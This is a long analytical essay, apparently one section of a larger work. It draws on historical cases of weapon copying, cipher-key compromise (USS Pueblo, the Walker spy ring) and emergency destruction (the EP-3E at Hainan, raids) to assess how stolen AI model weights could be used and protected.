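Russia's production of the Shahed may also show that know-how helps even when a country already has the weapon. Iran began supplying the drones in 2022, so Russia had plenty to take apart, yet in 2023 it signed a licence reportedly worth $1.75 billion before building its own. Politics will have played a part, but a licence can also bring drawings, suppliers and people to ask. A factory at Yelabuga now makes as many as 5,500 a month, according to FlightGlobal, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* judges that Russia has mastered the drone more thoroughly than Iran has.

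All of these factors depend partly on what the captor's own industry can already do. Experienced missile builders made the K-13, and the country that built the Tu-4 had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s. Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and experience that let someone use another's knowledge.

### The argument that copying has become harder

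Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge matter far more now than they did a century ago. A copier gains on the innovator only if it can acquire the necessary industry fairly easily and the know-how spreads fairly quickly. Both conditions held for most weapons in 1900, but the Gillis think that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

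A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 carried about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 carried 5.6 million. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also tightened. Three screw heads that stand less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can make a stealth aircraft much more visible to radar.

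In the early 1900s, manufacturers could use the same machine tools and skills to make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and later tanks. A modern fighter requires tools and test facilities that civilian companies have no use for. The knowledge also belongs to organisations more than to individuals. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector can bring only a fraction of the knowledge a copier needs.

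The Gillis test the theory on two rising powers. Britain's battleship Dreadnought made all earlier battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, had limited access to British technology and started late, partly because its navy minister opposed bigger ships. It still had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hitting their targets.

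China had far more help when it set out in the late 1990s to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth aircraft. It obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had come down in Serbia in 1999. It also bought Russian aircraft and engines, and between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion developing its own engines. Its fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, having taken about as long to develop as the F-22. The Gillis judged it still inferior to the F-22, with underpowered engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily.

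They also argue that copying saved China little money, estimating that the J-20 is 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than the F-22. The prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest for an aircraft they consider worse.

The comparison is less useful for studying captured equipment, because nobody captured an F-22. The J-20 has a different layout, with small extra wings near the nose, and the F-117 in Serbia was an older and very different aircraft. So the J-20 is better evidence about how far stolen files can help a state catch up than about how long it takes to copy a complete machine. The Gillis' most relevant case for that question is probably an American one. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, even though the United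 States had the designs, the finished aircraft and the industry.

Their verdict on the J-20 also dates from early 2019. China has since brought out another stealth fighter, the J-35A, which the US Air Force's chief of staff said in 2024 looked like a copy of the F-35. But Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports that, according to a US Air Force analysis, China treats stealth mainly as advanced technology, whereas American success came from combining it with every other part of an air campaign. The Air Force has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the Gillis' argument, since a wreck or a stolen file contains very little about how to use an aircraft.

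### Cheap drones and other replies

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military affairs, accepted the argument about stealth but not about weapons in general. He pointed out that many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and that whether they do is largely a matter of choice. He also doubted the choice of Dreadnought as a comparison, because it mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern match, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If Farley is right, the contrast between 1906 and 2017 comes partly from comparing an easy case with a hard one.

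The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the slow spread of stealth is remarkable because so much of the knowledge behind it was public. In 1962, a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and American professors had been writing about the engineering since the 1980s. They added that a second-best fighter or submarine may be worth little, because tiny defects can reveal it to an enemy's sensors.

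Horowitz disagreed with the Gillis before he was involved with LUCAS. They cite him among the scholars who thought specific technologies easy to copy, and he co-wrote a formal response to their article in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). At the Pentagon he found that the armed services had to get used to the idea that "second-best military capabilities might have real value". I think the disagreement is mainly about whether a second-best copy is useful, and that depends on the weapon. A stealth fighter that the enemy can detect has lost most of its purpose, but a LUCAS that flies a little slower than a Shahed is still useful because its owner can afford to lose it.

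The Gillis were too pessimistic about drones. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people had admitted, and that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". Three years later Russia was firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities. His claim that simple countermeasures work against drones has held up better, and Horowitz himself calls weapons like LUCAS "pretty easy to shoot down". LUCAS also faced easy conditions in its early use against Iran, where air defences were already degraded and nobody was seriously jamming GPS, which American officials expect China to do.

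Cheap drones therefore limit the scope of the Gillis' theory more than they refute it. Complexity slows copying, but some useful weapons are simple. Őzkan (2026) observes that strong states now copy weaker states' weapons, while weaker states also copy theirs.

### Running stolen weights and training a successor

The delays in these cases come mostly from manufacturing, which a thief who copies a weights file can skip. Tupolev's engineers spent most of two years producing a working copy, while someone with a complete weights file already has one.

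The Gillis regard a fighter's software as one of the hardest things to copy, because it works only when it fits the aircraft's hardware exactly. Someone who stole the F-22's flight software would still need an F-22 to use it. Model weights, by contrast, run on chips that manufacturers sell to many customers, so in this respect a stolen model is more like the Shahed, which has an off-the-shelf engine, than a stealth fighter.

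Some delays remain. A captor whose chips differ from the owner's may have to rewrite the software that runs the model, a milder version of the trouble Tupolev had copying the B-29 with metric sheet metal. Serving a large model quickly and cheaply also takes practice, although anyone who already runs large open-weight models will have had plenty. The captor doesn't need machine tools to copy the weights, but it does need chips to run them, and very few companies can make those.

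The Gillis' argument applies much more strongly to training a successor. Finished weights do not include the training data, the failed experiments or the reasons for choosing one method over another. Some of that knowledge is tacit, as it is in aircraft companies. The captor also needs enough computing power for a full training run. As Fogbank showed, even having the complete product may not be enough to make the next batch.

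How long a captor would be held back depends on its own AI industry. A state with no experience of training large models would be roughly where China was with jet engines. A state with strong laboratories would be more like the Soviet missile designers, who already knew their trade and could learn quickly from a better example. A captor could also train the stolen model further for its own purposes, which is easier than building a new one.

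Copying the B-29 was slow, but it forced Soviet industry to learn about plastics, electronics and much else. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this was the Tu-4's most important contribution. A state that only runs a stolen model gets the ability sooner but without that learning, so it may be no better prepared to replace the model once it is out of date.

### The copies that nobody hears about

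The four copies in the table are a poor sample because they all worked well enough for someone to show them off or use them. A state that gives up on a copy has little reason to announce it, so the known cases probably make copying look more reliable, and perhaps faster, than it is. Even the evidence of China's engine troubles comes partly from anonymous sources.

Successful copies that stay secret distort the picture in the other direction. The Wall Street Journal's report calls LUCAS the first "known" case in about half a century of the United States copying foreign military technology for its own use. The previous one was a Soviet pontoon bridge. Former officials would be unlikely to list a copy that was still secret, though they may be right that there were no others. Public claims are also a poor guide to a copy's quality, since Iran gains prestige from claiming a perfect copy of the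 RQ-170 whether or not it has one.

When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow in August 1947, Western observers hoped they were the three B-29s the Soviet Union was known to have kept. The display also included a fourth aircraft, a passenger version that could not have been one of the American bombers, so the observers had to accept that Tupolev had copied the B-29. A state that runs a stolen model for its own intelligence staff would have no need to display it, so the thefts that become known may well exclude the most successful ones.

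## Keeping the secret in a key that can be changed

An aircraft or a radar carries its secrets in its design, so a state that loses one cannot get those secrets back. Cipher machines scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Their designers can avoid a permanent loss by assuming that an enemy will capture a machine and keeping the secret in a cryptographic key, a value that users can change at will. In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about the machine except the key.

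American cipher machines followed this principle in 1968, when North Korea captured ten of them aboard the spy ship USS Pueblo. The United States changed its keys and judged its later messages safe. That judgment was wrong because John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, was already selling keys to the Soviet Union.

### What a new key protects

In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, Boak (1973) explained to new National Security Agency (NSA) staff that the key fully determines how a machine scrambles a message. The sender and the recipient each need a copy of the key.

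Suppose several ships carry the same simple device, which replaces each letter with one further along the alphabet. The key is the number of places to move. On Monday the key is 3, so SAIL becomes VDLO. On Monday night an enemy captures one of the ships, with the device and Monday's key aboard. If the enemy has been recording the fleet's radio messages, it can now read all of Monday's by counting back three places. On Tuesday the other ships change the key to 7, so SAIL becomes ZHPS, and the enemy gets WEMP when it counts back three places.

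The fleet has protected Tuesday's messages without replacing any devices, but it can't protect Monday's, because the enemy has already recorded them and has the key. This toy cipher has only 25 useful keys, so the enemy could try them all. A serious machine has far too many settings to try, but a new key protects its messages in the same way.

To read a message, an eavesdropper therefore needs a recording of it, the right key, and the machine or an equivalent. The Soviet Union had little trouble obtaining recordings. Boak told his students that the Soviet interception effort probably employed more people than the American and British efforts combined.

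### The machines and keys aboard Pueblo

Pueblo was an old Army cargo ship that the Navy and NSA had refitted for electronic surveillance, according to the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* (2026). On 23 January 1968 North Korean warships attacked it off the port of Wonsan, killed one sailor and took the other 82 men prisoner. North Korea held them for eleven months, so NSA could not ask them until the end of the year what had happened to the machines.

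The Pueblo carried four types of cipher machine, according to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*. It had one KL-47, an ageing rotor machine, and two KW-7s, which encrypted teleprinter messages as operators sent them. Its three KWR-37s received a naval intelligence broadcast. It also had four KG-14s, which worked alongside the KWR-37s, but it could not use them because it had left their current keys ashore.

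The keys were printed lists and cards. Pueblo was supposed to have the keys for January, February and March 1968, but it also had a large stock from the previous November and December. Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. The Navy had mailed the ship a list authorising it to destroy the old keys, but the Post Office returned it undelivered.

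The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines, according to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, AGER-2*. Working in a crowded room with sledgehammers, fire axes and smaller hammers, they wrecked the KL-47 and its rotors and did a fairly thorough job on one KW-7. They didn't reach the second KW-7 until the North Koreans had boarded. By then they couldn't find a hammer, so they threw most of its circuit boards against the wall. They left the spare parts kits untouched, tore up about half of the seven repair manuals without burning them, and threw no machines or manuals overboard. Elsewhere on the ship, men were burning keys and other papers until gunfire wounded several of them, and the burning never properly resumed.

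The survivors could not say which keys they had destroyed, so NSA had to presume that North Korea had them all. NSA also thought the North Koreans could very probably assemble at least one working KW-7, KWR-37 and KG-14. An interrogator who knew electronics well noticed that one crewman's diagrams of the KW-7 were wrong, then showed him pages from the captured manual and told him to explain them. NSA estimated that the interrogations saved North Korea three to six months of analysis.

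### Why NSA judged later messages safe

On 24 January, the day after the capture, the United States ordered everyone who held the same keys as Pueblo for the main machines to stop using those keys. By 1 March it had replaced the keys for future months that Pueblo had been carrying. A captor with a working KW-7 now needed a key it presumably did not have. In NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), the agency's deputy director, Louis Tordella, put the absolute threat that the lost machines posed to future messages at "zero".

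NSA had prepared for such losses when it designed the KW-7 for use near the front line, and eight had already gone missing in Southeast Asia. NSA thought a captured KG-14 would still save Soviet codebreakers years of working out how it operated, but they would need a key to read any messages.

Anyone with the November and December keys could read past messages they had recorded in those months. NSA estimated that about 117,000 messages were at risk, not counting those sent on the KW-7, for which it had no figures. It doubted that North Korea could have intercepted that many. The Soviet Union could have, but it also needed the captured keys and recordings with accurate timing to read them.

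NSA knew within hours that the ship was lost, but it learned that the old keys had been aboard only when the crew came home almost a year later. In January it had presumed that the crew had followed the rules, so nobody reviewed the old messages to see what an enemy might learn from them. By the time NSA learned otherwise, much of the broadcast material no longer existed, and it could not assess the damage.

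A new key also doesn't protect papers that can be read without one. By NSA's estimate, North Korea got between 50 and 80 per cent of the classified documents aboard, and the loss of the information in them about American eavesdropping was without precedent in the agency's history. A new key doesn't hide the ideas in a machine either. One American evaluation, quoted by the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence, called the probable loss of the machines' logic an intelligence coup "without parallel in modern history". That judgement was about the long-term loss of technology, and the evaluation agreed with Tordella that the loss of specific messages was probably small. NSA was also concerned about losing the technology, because other countries could use American ideas to make their own messages harder to read.

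NSA also noted that its confidence depended on the keys staying secret. Knowledge of the machines would greatly help anyone who stole keys, and the captured documents described how the Navy distributed the keys. NSA therefore expected more attempts to steal them.

### John Walker's key lists

In October 1967 Walker, a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, photocopied a secret document, drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy. The document gave the next month's settings for the KL-47, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). In early January 1968, a few weeks before North Korea captured Pueblo, he delivered a key list for the KW-7.

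Walker's first sales came before the capture. USNI News notes that Walker and two officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, all dated his first visit to the embassy to October 1967, though *Decade of the Spy*, part of an American government reader on counterintelligence, puts it in late 1968.

Before Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radio specialist. Whitworth kept copying secret material, including key lists for the kinds of machines Pueblo had carried, until he retired in 1983.

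NSA was right that a captured KW-7 is of little use without a key, but it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had no keys (Prados and Cheevers 2014, *Spy Ship Pueblo*). Changing the keys more often would not have solved the problem, because people like Walker received each new list.

The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after more than 17 years of spying, on a lead from his former wife, Barbara. She had known about the spying since roughly its first year and told the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her suspected that her story came from drink and resentment, and recommended no action. Her report sat in an inactive file for a month until a supervisor noticed it during a routine check.

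In her thesis on the Walker case, Major Laura Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not, "even in theory", detect illicit copying (abstract reproduced in Whitecaps, *Masters thesis analysis of spy case*, 2005). A key list would still be in its safe when an auditor checked, even if Walker had photographed it the night before.

### What is known about Soviet use of the machines

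The best evidence that the Soviet Union read American messages comes from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in July 1985. His superiors had briefed him on the case so that he could work out how the Americans had caught Walker. He told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. That figure is second-hand, because Yurchenko got it from colleagues. Smith (1997), a US Navy captain, thinks in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that the Soviets could have read far more messages than that, but accepts that there is no way of knowing which ones they did read.

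To decipher a million messages, the KGB must have had working machines or something equivalent, but it is only an inference that these came from Pueblo. Within days of the capture, a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which American officials speculated came from the ship. The KGB also sent a team of experts to Wonsan, according to USNI News. NSA had no firm evidence that North Korea had shared the captured papers, but thought it reasonable to assume that it had. The Soviet Union may not have needed Pueblo's machines. Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo* cites an account in which KW-7s lost in Vietnam had almost certainly reached the Soviet Union already.

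Oleg Kalugin, the first KGB officer to manage Walker, has suggested that North Korea may have seized the ship because the Soviets wanted to study the machines described in Walker's documents. This remains unproven. The timing fits, and Heath thought a connection was more than likely, but an American intelligence memorandum written five days after the capture said that the North Koreans had "apparently acted independently".

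Accounts also conflict on how current Walker's keys were. He claimed that he mostly sold old lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. Probably few commentators believe this, according to USNI News, and the first list he sold was for the following month. But in the early years the KGB planned only two deliveries a year, so many of the keys must have been out of date when they reached Moscow.

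Someone with an old key can still read recorded messages that were encrypted with it. Smith thinks many of the messages were months old by the time anyone in Moscow read them, and that most had doubtful tactical value. He thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned from them about its own inferiority and the next generation of American weapons. Boris Solomatin, the KGB station chief who recruited Walker, similarly said the material helped the Soviets understand "how your military actually thinks".

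### Losses that the owner does not notice

After Pueblo, and again after the Hainan landing in 2001, the United States knew it had lost keys and could replace them, but while Walker was spying it did not know that any needed replacing.

Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. From the early 1970s, Rich Haver, an experienced naval intelligence analyst, sometimes wondered privately whether the Soviets were reading American communications, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable supply movements.

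Smith compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which never discovered that Britain was reading messages from its Enigma cipher machines. The British used what they learned only when they had a plausible cover story, so the Germans could always blame spies, radar or air reconnaissance. The German service that investigated suspected leaks was also responsible for the ciphers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers*, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was repeatedly told that the ciphers were unbreakable.

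Smith suspects that NSA had a similar bias towards trusting its own systems. New cipher systems for a whole navy would also have been enormously expensive, which discouraged anyone from concluding that the existing ones had failed. Britain, by contrast, worked out that the Germans were reading its naval messages and defeated the effort by introducing an improved cipher.

### Weights in storage and weights in use

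Model weights are a file, so their owner can encrypt them in storage, much as a sender encrypts a message with a key. If the cipher is sound, a thief who copies the file without the key gets terabytes of unreadable data.

But replacing the key does less to protect weights than it does to protect messages. A new key can protect tomorrow's naval messages even if the enemy has read every message up to today, because those messages contain new secrets, whereas the weights stay the same. If a thief has the key but has not yet copied the encrypted file, the owner can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, delete the old version and lose nothing. If the thief has the encrypted file but not the key, the old key will always open that copy, so the owner has to destroy the old key or keep it secret for as long as the model matters.

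Model weights could need protection for a long time. Boak pointed out that an artillery spotter's message needs protection only until the shell lands, while some top-secret messages need it for centuries. Weights fall in between, and an owner worried about misuse has to protect them for longer than one worried only about competitors.

A model in use is more exposed, because the processor needs the weights in readable form to calculate with them. Confidential computing can keep them encrypted until they are inside the processor, which leaves a thief fewer places to find a readable copy. But a thief who can copy the readable weights doesn't need the key. Similarly, NSA considered the loss of Pueblo's January key for the intelligence broadcast "incidental", because the ship had kept most of that month's decrypted messages on file and North Korea presumably had those too.

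Once someone has copied readable weights, the owner cannot revoke them. Weights resemble a key in that they are secret numbers, and the chips and software cannot reproduce the model without them. But a navy that loses a key can print another, and the lost one will not open any new messages. Training a new model gives a developer no such protection, because the stolen one still works as well as before.

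Encryption also gives the owner something much smaller to guard, but that makes it easier to steal. Terabytes of weights are hard to move unnoticed, whereas a month's key list for a KW-7 was a single printed page. Walker's early deliveries had to fit inside a soda can. The Navy printed 600 copies of each edition of some KW-7 lists, so the KGB had many possible sellers. A developer can protect its keys much better, because a modern security chip can use a key without revealing it to any employee. Such a chip would have kept Walker from photographing the keys, but it would not stop an employee authorized to decrypt the weights from stealing them.

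Detecting a theft is very useful, even though it does not bring readable weights back. An owner who knows about the theft can look for weaknesses that the thief may be studying, warn its government that a rival now has the model, and close the route, which the thief might otherwise use to steal the next model. Solomatin contrasted Walker, who gave the KGB a continuing supply of information, with another American spy, whose most important information, the names of Soviet traitors, was useful only once. A thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could likewise copy each new model, and an inventory would not reveal the theft because the original files would still be in place.

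## Destroying secrets before capture

Changing a key protects future messages but not the other secrets aboard a captured ship or aircraft. The crew has to destroy those before the enemy arrives, which armed forces call emergency destruction. Crews often fail to finish, as happened aboard Pueblo in 1968. The best-documented failure since then happened on an American reconnaissance aircraft in 2001. It carried cipher machines, whose designers expected some to be lost, and eavesdropping equipment, whose owners relied on the crew to destroy it. Investigators could therefore compare the two approaches in the same incident.

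### The landing on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3E surveillance plane was listening to Chinese military signals from international airspace, about 70 miles off Hainan Island. A Chinese fighter flew too close and hit one of its propellers. The fighter broke in half, and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained full control. He told the crew to prepare to jump, then to prepare for a sea landing, and then decided to land at Lingshui, a Chinese military airfield on Hainan.

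China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. Meanwhile, investigators from the Navy, NSA and other services worked out what China might have learned. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, obtained their classified July 2001 report in 2013, and The Intercept published it in 2017 as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*.

The investigators debriefed the whole crew in two rounds, re-enacted the crew's attempts to destroy equipment, and examined the returned aircraft. The first round lasted 42 hours instead of the recommended 72 because officials wanted the crew home for Easter. The second came more than 30 days later, when the crew's memories were less accurate.

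They rated each loss by how hard it would be to recover from. "Low" meant little or no damage, repairable with a normal level of effort by the United States. "Medium" meant significant damage, repairable with a concerted effort, and "high" meant grave damage that nobody could repair. They also assumed the worst case, that China fully exploited everything it obtained, so the ratings describe what the United States stood to lose rather than what China gained.

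### What the crew destroyed

The investigators' timeline puts the landing 29 minutes after the collision and has the crew staying aboard for about 26 minutes more. Public accounts differ. Pentagon spokesmen gave 15 to 20 minutes in the air and about 20 on the ground, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), while The Intercept's *Burn After Reading* gives about 40 minutes before landing. The times China announced imply 26 minutes in the air, so the investigators' figure is probably about right.

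The crew spent the first minutes of that time putting on parachutes, and one of them told The Intercept that about 20 minutes remained when they began destroying material. The investigators still concluded that the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the aircraft.

The crew threw out about 95 per cent of the sensitive keys and codebooks, along with two laptops and some data tapes. An officer pushed them through an emergency hatch while three others held him so that he would not be sucked out.

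Destroying things inside the aircraft went worse. The crew had no shredder, and their main tool was the fire axe, a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. They tore paper by hand, stretched tapes, and dropped and stamped on laptops. Someone used a metal box of keys as a hammer until it burst open, and others had to gather up the contents. The crew mostly hit screens and controls, which were close at hand and broke easily. The tuners and signal processors mattered far more, but they survived because they were sturdy and hard to reach.

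Many of the crew also did not know where they were going. They had put on helmets and the damaged aircraft was extremely noisy, so hardly anyone could make out the announcements. The officer responsible for intercepted communications expected the aircraft to come down in the sea, so operators packed secret papers into satchels and put them in a cabinet, and someone put an undamaged laptop in the galley. This would have made sense over deep water, where the squadron planned to let the secrets sink with the aircraft. But the aircraft was landing, and some of the crew realised this only when they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

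### Cipher machines and eavesdropping equipment

| Material | What the crew did | What stayed on the aircraft | Damage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher machines | Erased the keys in their memories | 16 machines without keys | Low |
| Keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95 per cent and tore up the rest | Torn paper, including 16 keys | Low |
| Two computers for processing signals | Threw one on the floor and stowed the other | All their software and data | Medium |
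| Eavesdropping documents | Threw out some | Most of them | Medium |

Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced all the keys that had been on the aircraft except a worldwide key that military users needed to check that GPS signals were genuine. About 250,000 users had that key, and replacing it took until 12 April. Nobody noticed any interference with GPS in the meantime.

China might still have read some American messages from 31 March and 1 April, if it had recorded them and could piece the torn keys together. But little traffic had gone out that weekend, and the investigators thought it would be of little use to China. They rated the damage from the lost cipher equipment and keys as low.

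The eavesdropping side assumed in its rules that crews would always protect or destroy secret material, so it had no other protection if they failed. The two most sensitive computers on the aircraft held software for collecting and analysing foreign signals. Other material showed which Chinese signals the Americans wanted to collect, and one tape held 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications. The investigators rated the damage as medium for tactical eavesdropping, which ships and aircraft do close to a target. They rated it as low for American eavesdropping on China as a whole, because China learned nothing about more secret methods, such as satellites.

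This is good evidence for designing equipment on the assumption that it will be lost, though the comparison is imperfect. The crew disposed of the keys much more thoroughly than the computers, which helped to keep the first rating low. Other parties had also already obtained every type of cipher machine left on the aircraft, and parts of one type had turned up on internet auction sites, so losing the machines did less damage. Still, changing the keys would have protected later messages even if the crew had thrown nothing out, whereas the United States had no equivalent way to make the captured software useless.

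### The destruction tests

Testers at the Aberdeen Test Center, a US Army site, tried to repeat what the crew had done to three computers. They threw one to the floor from about five feet, once and then several times. For the two laptops, the test plan called for someone weighing 180 to 200 pounds to stamp on the keyboard until the machine broke into pieces. None of the three computers was damaged badly enough for the investigators to rule out data recovery.

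The investigators concluded that China had copied the hard disks of the two most sensitive computers before breaking them. Both disks came back from China shattered, which could have been the crew's work. But one of the computers, the laptop from the galley, had no visible damage on the outside, and when testers repeated what the crew had done to the other, the disk survived.

They relied mainly on the returned computers and treated the tests as supporting evidence. One test laptop was a slightly different model from the original, and the testers did not try to reproduce the kicks that one computer had received between throws.

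### Training, and the case for encryption

Only one member of the crew had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had learned about the procedures without practising them, and eight had no training in them. By contrast, the crew had practised parachute drills "about a million times," the crew member told The Intercept. The investigators called the lack of destruction training the primary cause of the losses and put much of the responsibility on the commands that had prepared the crew.

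Public accounts differed from the investigators' findings. On 13 April 2001 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the crew had done "an excellent job" in the time available. The Congressional Research Service wrote later that year that crews had received extensive training in emergency destruction and that destruction devices were in place. The investigators are the better source because they interviewed everyone who had been on the aircraft and checked the training records, while Rumsfeld spoke two weeks before the Navy and NSA set up the investigating team.

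The investigators recommended more drills and better tools, both of which would have helped. More ambitiously, they proposed depending less on destruction. Eavesdropping systems would follow the example of the cipher machines, with encryption to make the contents of a captured laptop useless and software to overwrite disks quickly. Some Air Force reconnaissance aircraft could already overwrite their disks on a single command.

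They also wanted crews to carry less. The EP-3E had carried programming source code, the names of several dozen intelligence employees, and nearly a month's worth of keys not due for use until well after the flight.

### What China may have gained

By July 2001 the United States had not detected any change in Chinese communications as a result of the landing, but the investigators expected that it might take several years to see how China used what it had learned. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of American intelligence, made the same point to The Intercept. Jason Healey, a former Air Force signals intelligence officer, doubted that China had learned much new about what such aircraft collected, but thought the naval tape could have given Chinese cryptographers useful hints.

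Luck may have limited the damage. Osborn said that much of his aircraft's equipment was outdated and that a major upgrade was two weeks away. Observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought that reverse engineering the equipment would be slow in any case, and that China would benefit mainly by learning what the Americans were listening to and making it harder to hear. As with Second World War radars, the equipment seemed easier to counter than to copy.

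The journalist Seymour Hersh gave a much more alarming account in 2010. He wrote that the United States had not understood the full extent of its losses until late 2008, when the NSA picked up signs that China was reading American naval messages. Hersh did not explain why anyone connected this with the EP-3E, and the connection is doubtful. The Americans had replaced the keys from the aircraft seven years earlier, so China would have needed either newer keys from another source or a flaw in the machines themselves.

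### Aircraft left behind on raids

Troops on raids have had mixed results destroying secrets, even though they can bring explosives, which should make destruction easier than it was for a crew with one hatchet.

On 2 May 2011, one of two modified Black Hawk helicopters crashed during the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The raiders demolished it before they left, but the tail, which had landed outside the compound wall, survived. Experts who saw photographs of the wreckage concluded that it was a stealth version of the Black Hawk, according to *Reports* (Memmott, 2011). The explosives may have destroyed the most sensitive electronics, but the tail revealed a helicopter that the United States had never announced.

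It is unclear whether China learned more than that. The Financial Times reported that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers photograph the wreck and take samples. American officials told the New York Times that this had probably happened, but that they had no definitive proof. Their evidence was mostly intercepted conversations in which Pakistani officials discussed inviting the Chinese. China's defence ministry called the story "totally unfounded and extremely absurd", according to Dawn's *China rejects report of bin Laden raid copter access* (2011), and a senior Pakistani official also denied it. Senator John Kerry arranged the return of the wreck two weeks after the raid, which left enough time for an inspection.

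The attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980 shows how much depends on the few minutes before a crew leaves its aircraft. One helicopter landed early in the desert with a suspected rotor fault. Another helicopter picked up the crew, who took all their classified material with them, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation*.

Later that night, at the refuelling site, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft full of fuel. Both exploded, killing eight men, and the commanders ordered everyone to abandon the remaining helicopters, according to a later US defence department account. Halloran reported exploding ammunition and flying shrapnel in *How America's hopes were abandoned in the desert*. In their hurry, the crews left maps and coordinates in the helicopters, according to Australian Aviation's *Air Safety*.

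American troops had more time in Iran in April 2026. They had gone in to rescue an airman whose fighter Iran had shot down, and two of their MC-130 transport aircraft could not take off again. The commandos waited a couple of hours while other aircraft came to fetch them in waves. Stewart, Ali and Pamuk (2026) reported in *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course* that the troops destroyed both transports and four helicopters rather than leave sensitive equipment behind.

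Iranian state television soon showed smoke rising from what it said was a transport aircraft and two helicopters, according to the Associated Press's *During the rescue of the F-15 airman in Iran* (2026). An image analyst could still roughly identify the type of transport from the wreckage. That is little evidence of the condition of the electronics, and no public source shows whether anything sensitive survived.

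### Devices that destroy themselves

Engineers have long tried to make equipment destroy its own secrets without relying on the crew. In the Second World War, British and American aircraft carried radio sets that identified them to friendly radar. Many of these sets contained a small explosive charge. An airman could fire it by pressing two buttons, and a switch would fire it automatically in a crash. Such a charge works only if the secret part is fragile, and British engineers had no practical charge that could destroy the copper block of the H2S radar's magnetron.

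The U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960 had an explosive charge to wreck its camera, but the pilot had to start the timer by hand. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, later said he could not reach the switches as the aircraft fell apart. The Soviet Union put the wreckage on display in Moscow.

An unmanned aircraft avoids that problem, but it has to detect automatically that something has gone wrong. The D-21, an unmanned American reconnaissance aircraft, was designed to drop its camera and film for collection and then blow itself up. On its first mission over China, in 1969, it failed to turn round, flew on into the Soviet Union and came down there. Soviet engineers studied the wreckage and designed their own version, but never built it.

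The trigger is the hardest part to get right. A crash switch sensitive enough to fire in every crash may also fire in a hard landing with people on board, while a less sensitive one may not fire when an aircraft comes down gently in enemy territory. Explosives also endanger the mechanics who work around them every day. Designers therefore have good reasons to use small charges and less sensitive triggers, but both make it more likely that something useful survives. The Special Operations Review Group, which examined the failed hostage rescue of 1980, listed destruct devices on helicopters among the issues it considered.

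### Why crews hesitate

Crews often still need the equipment they are supposed to destroy. On the EP-3E, someone cut the power to a secure satellite radio during the destruction, which wiped its frequencies and left the aircraft out of contact until after it landed. The crew got through again only because an officer remembered the frequency. In the rush, the crew also destroyed the emergency checklists while the pilots were trying to land the badly damaged aircraft.

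Air Force crews on similar missions partly solved this problem by destroying their secrets in two stages. They started with whatever they could do without, such as spare disks and used tapes, and left the rest until they were sure. This lets a crew begin early without relying entirely on its first guess about what will happen.

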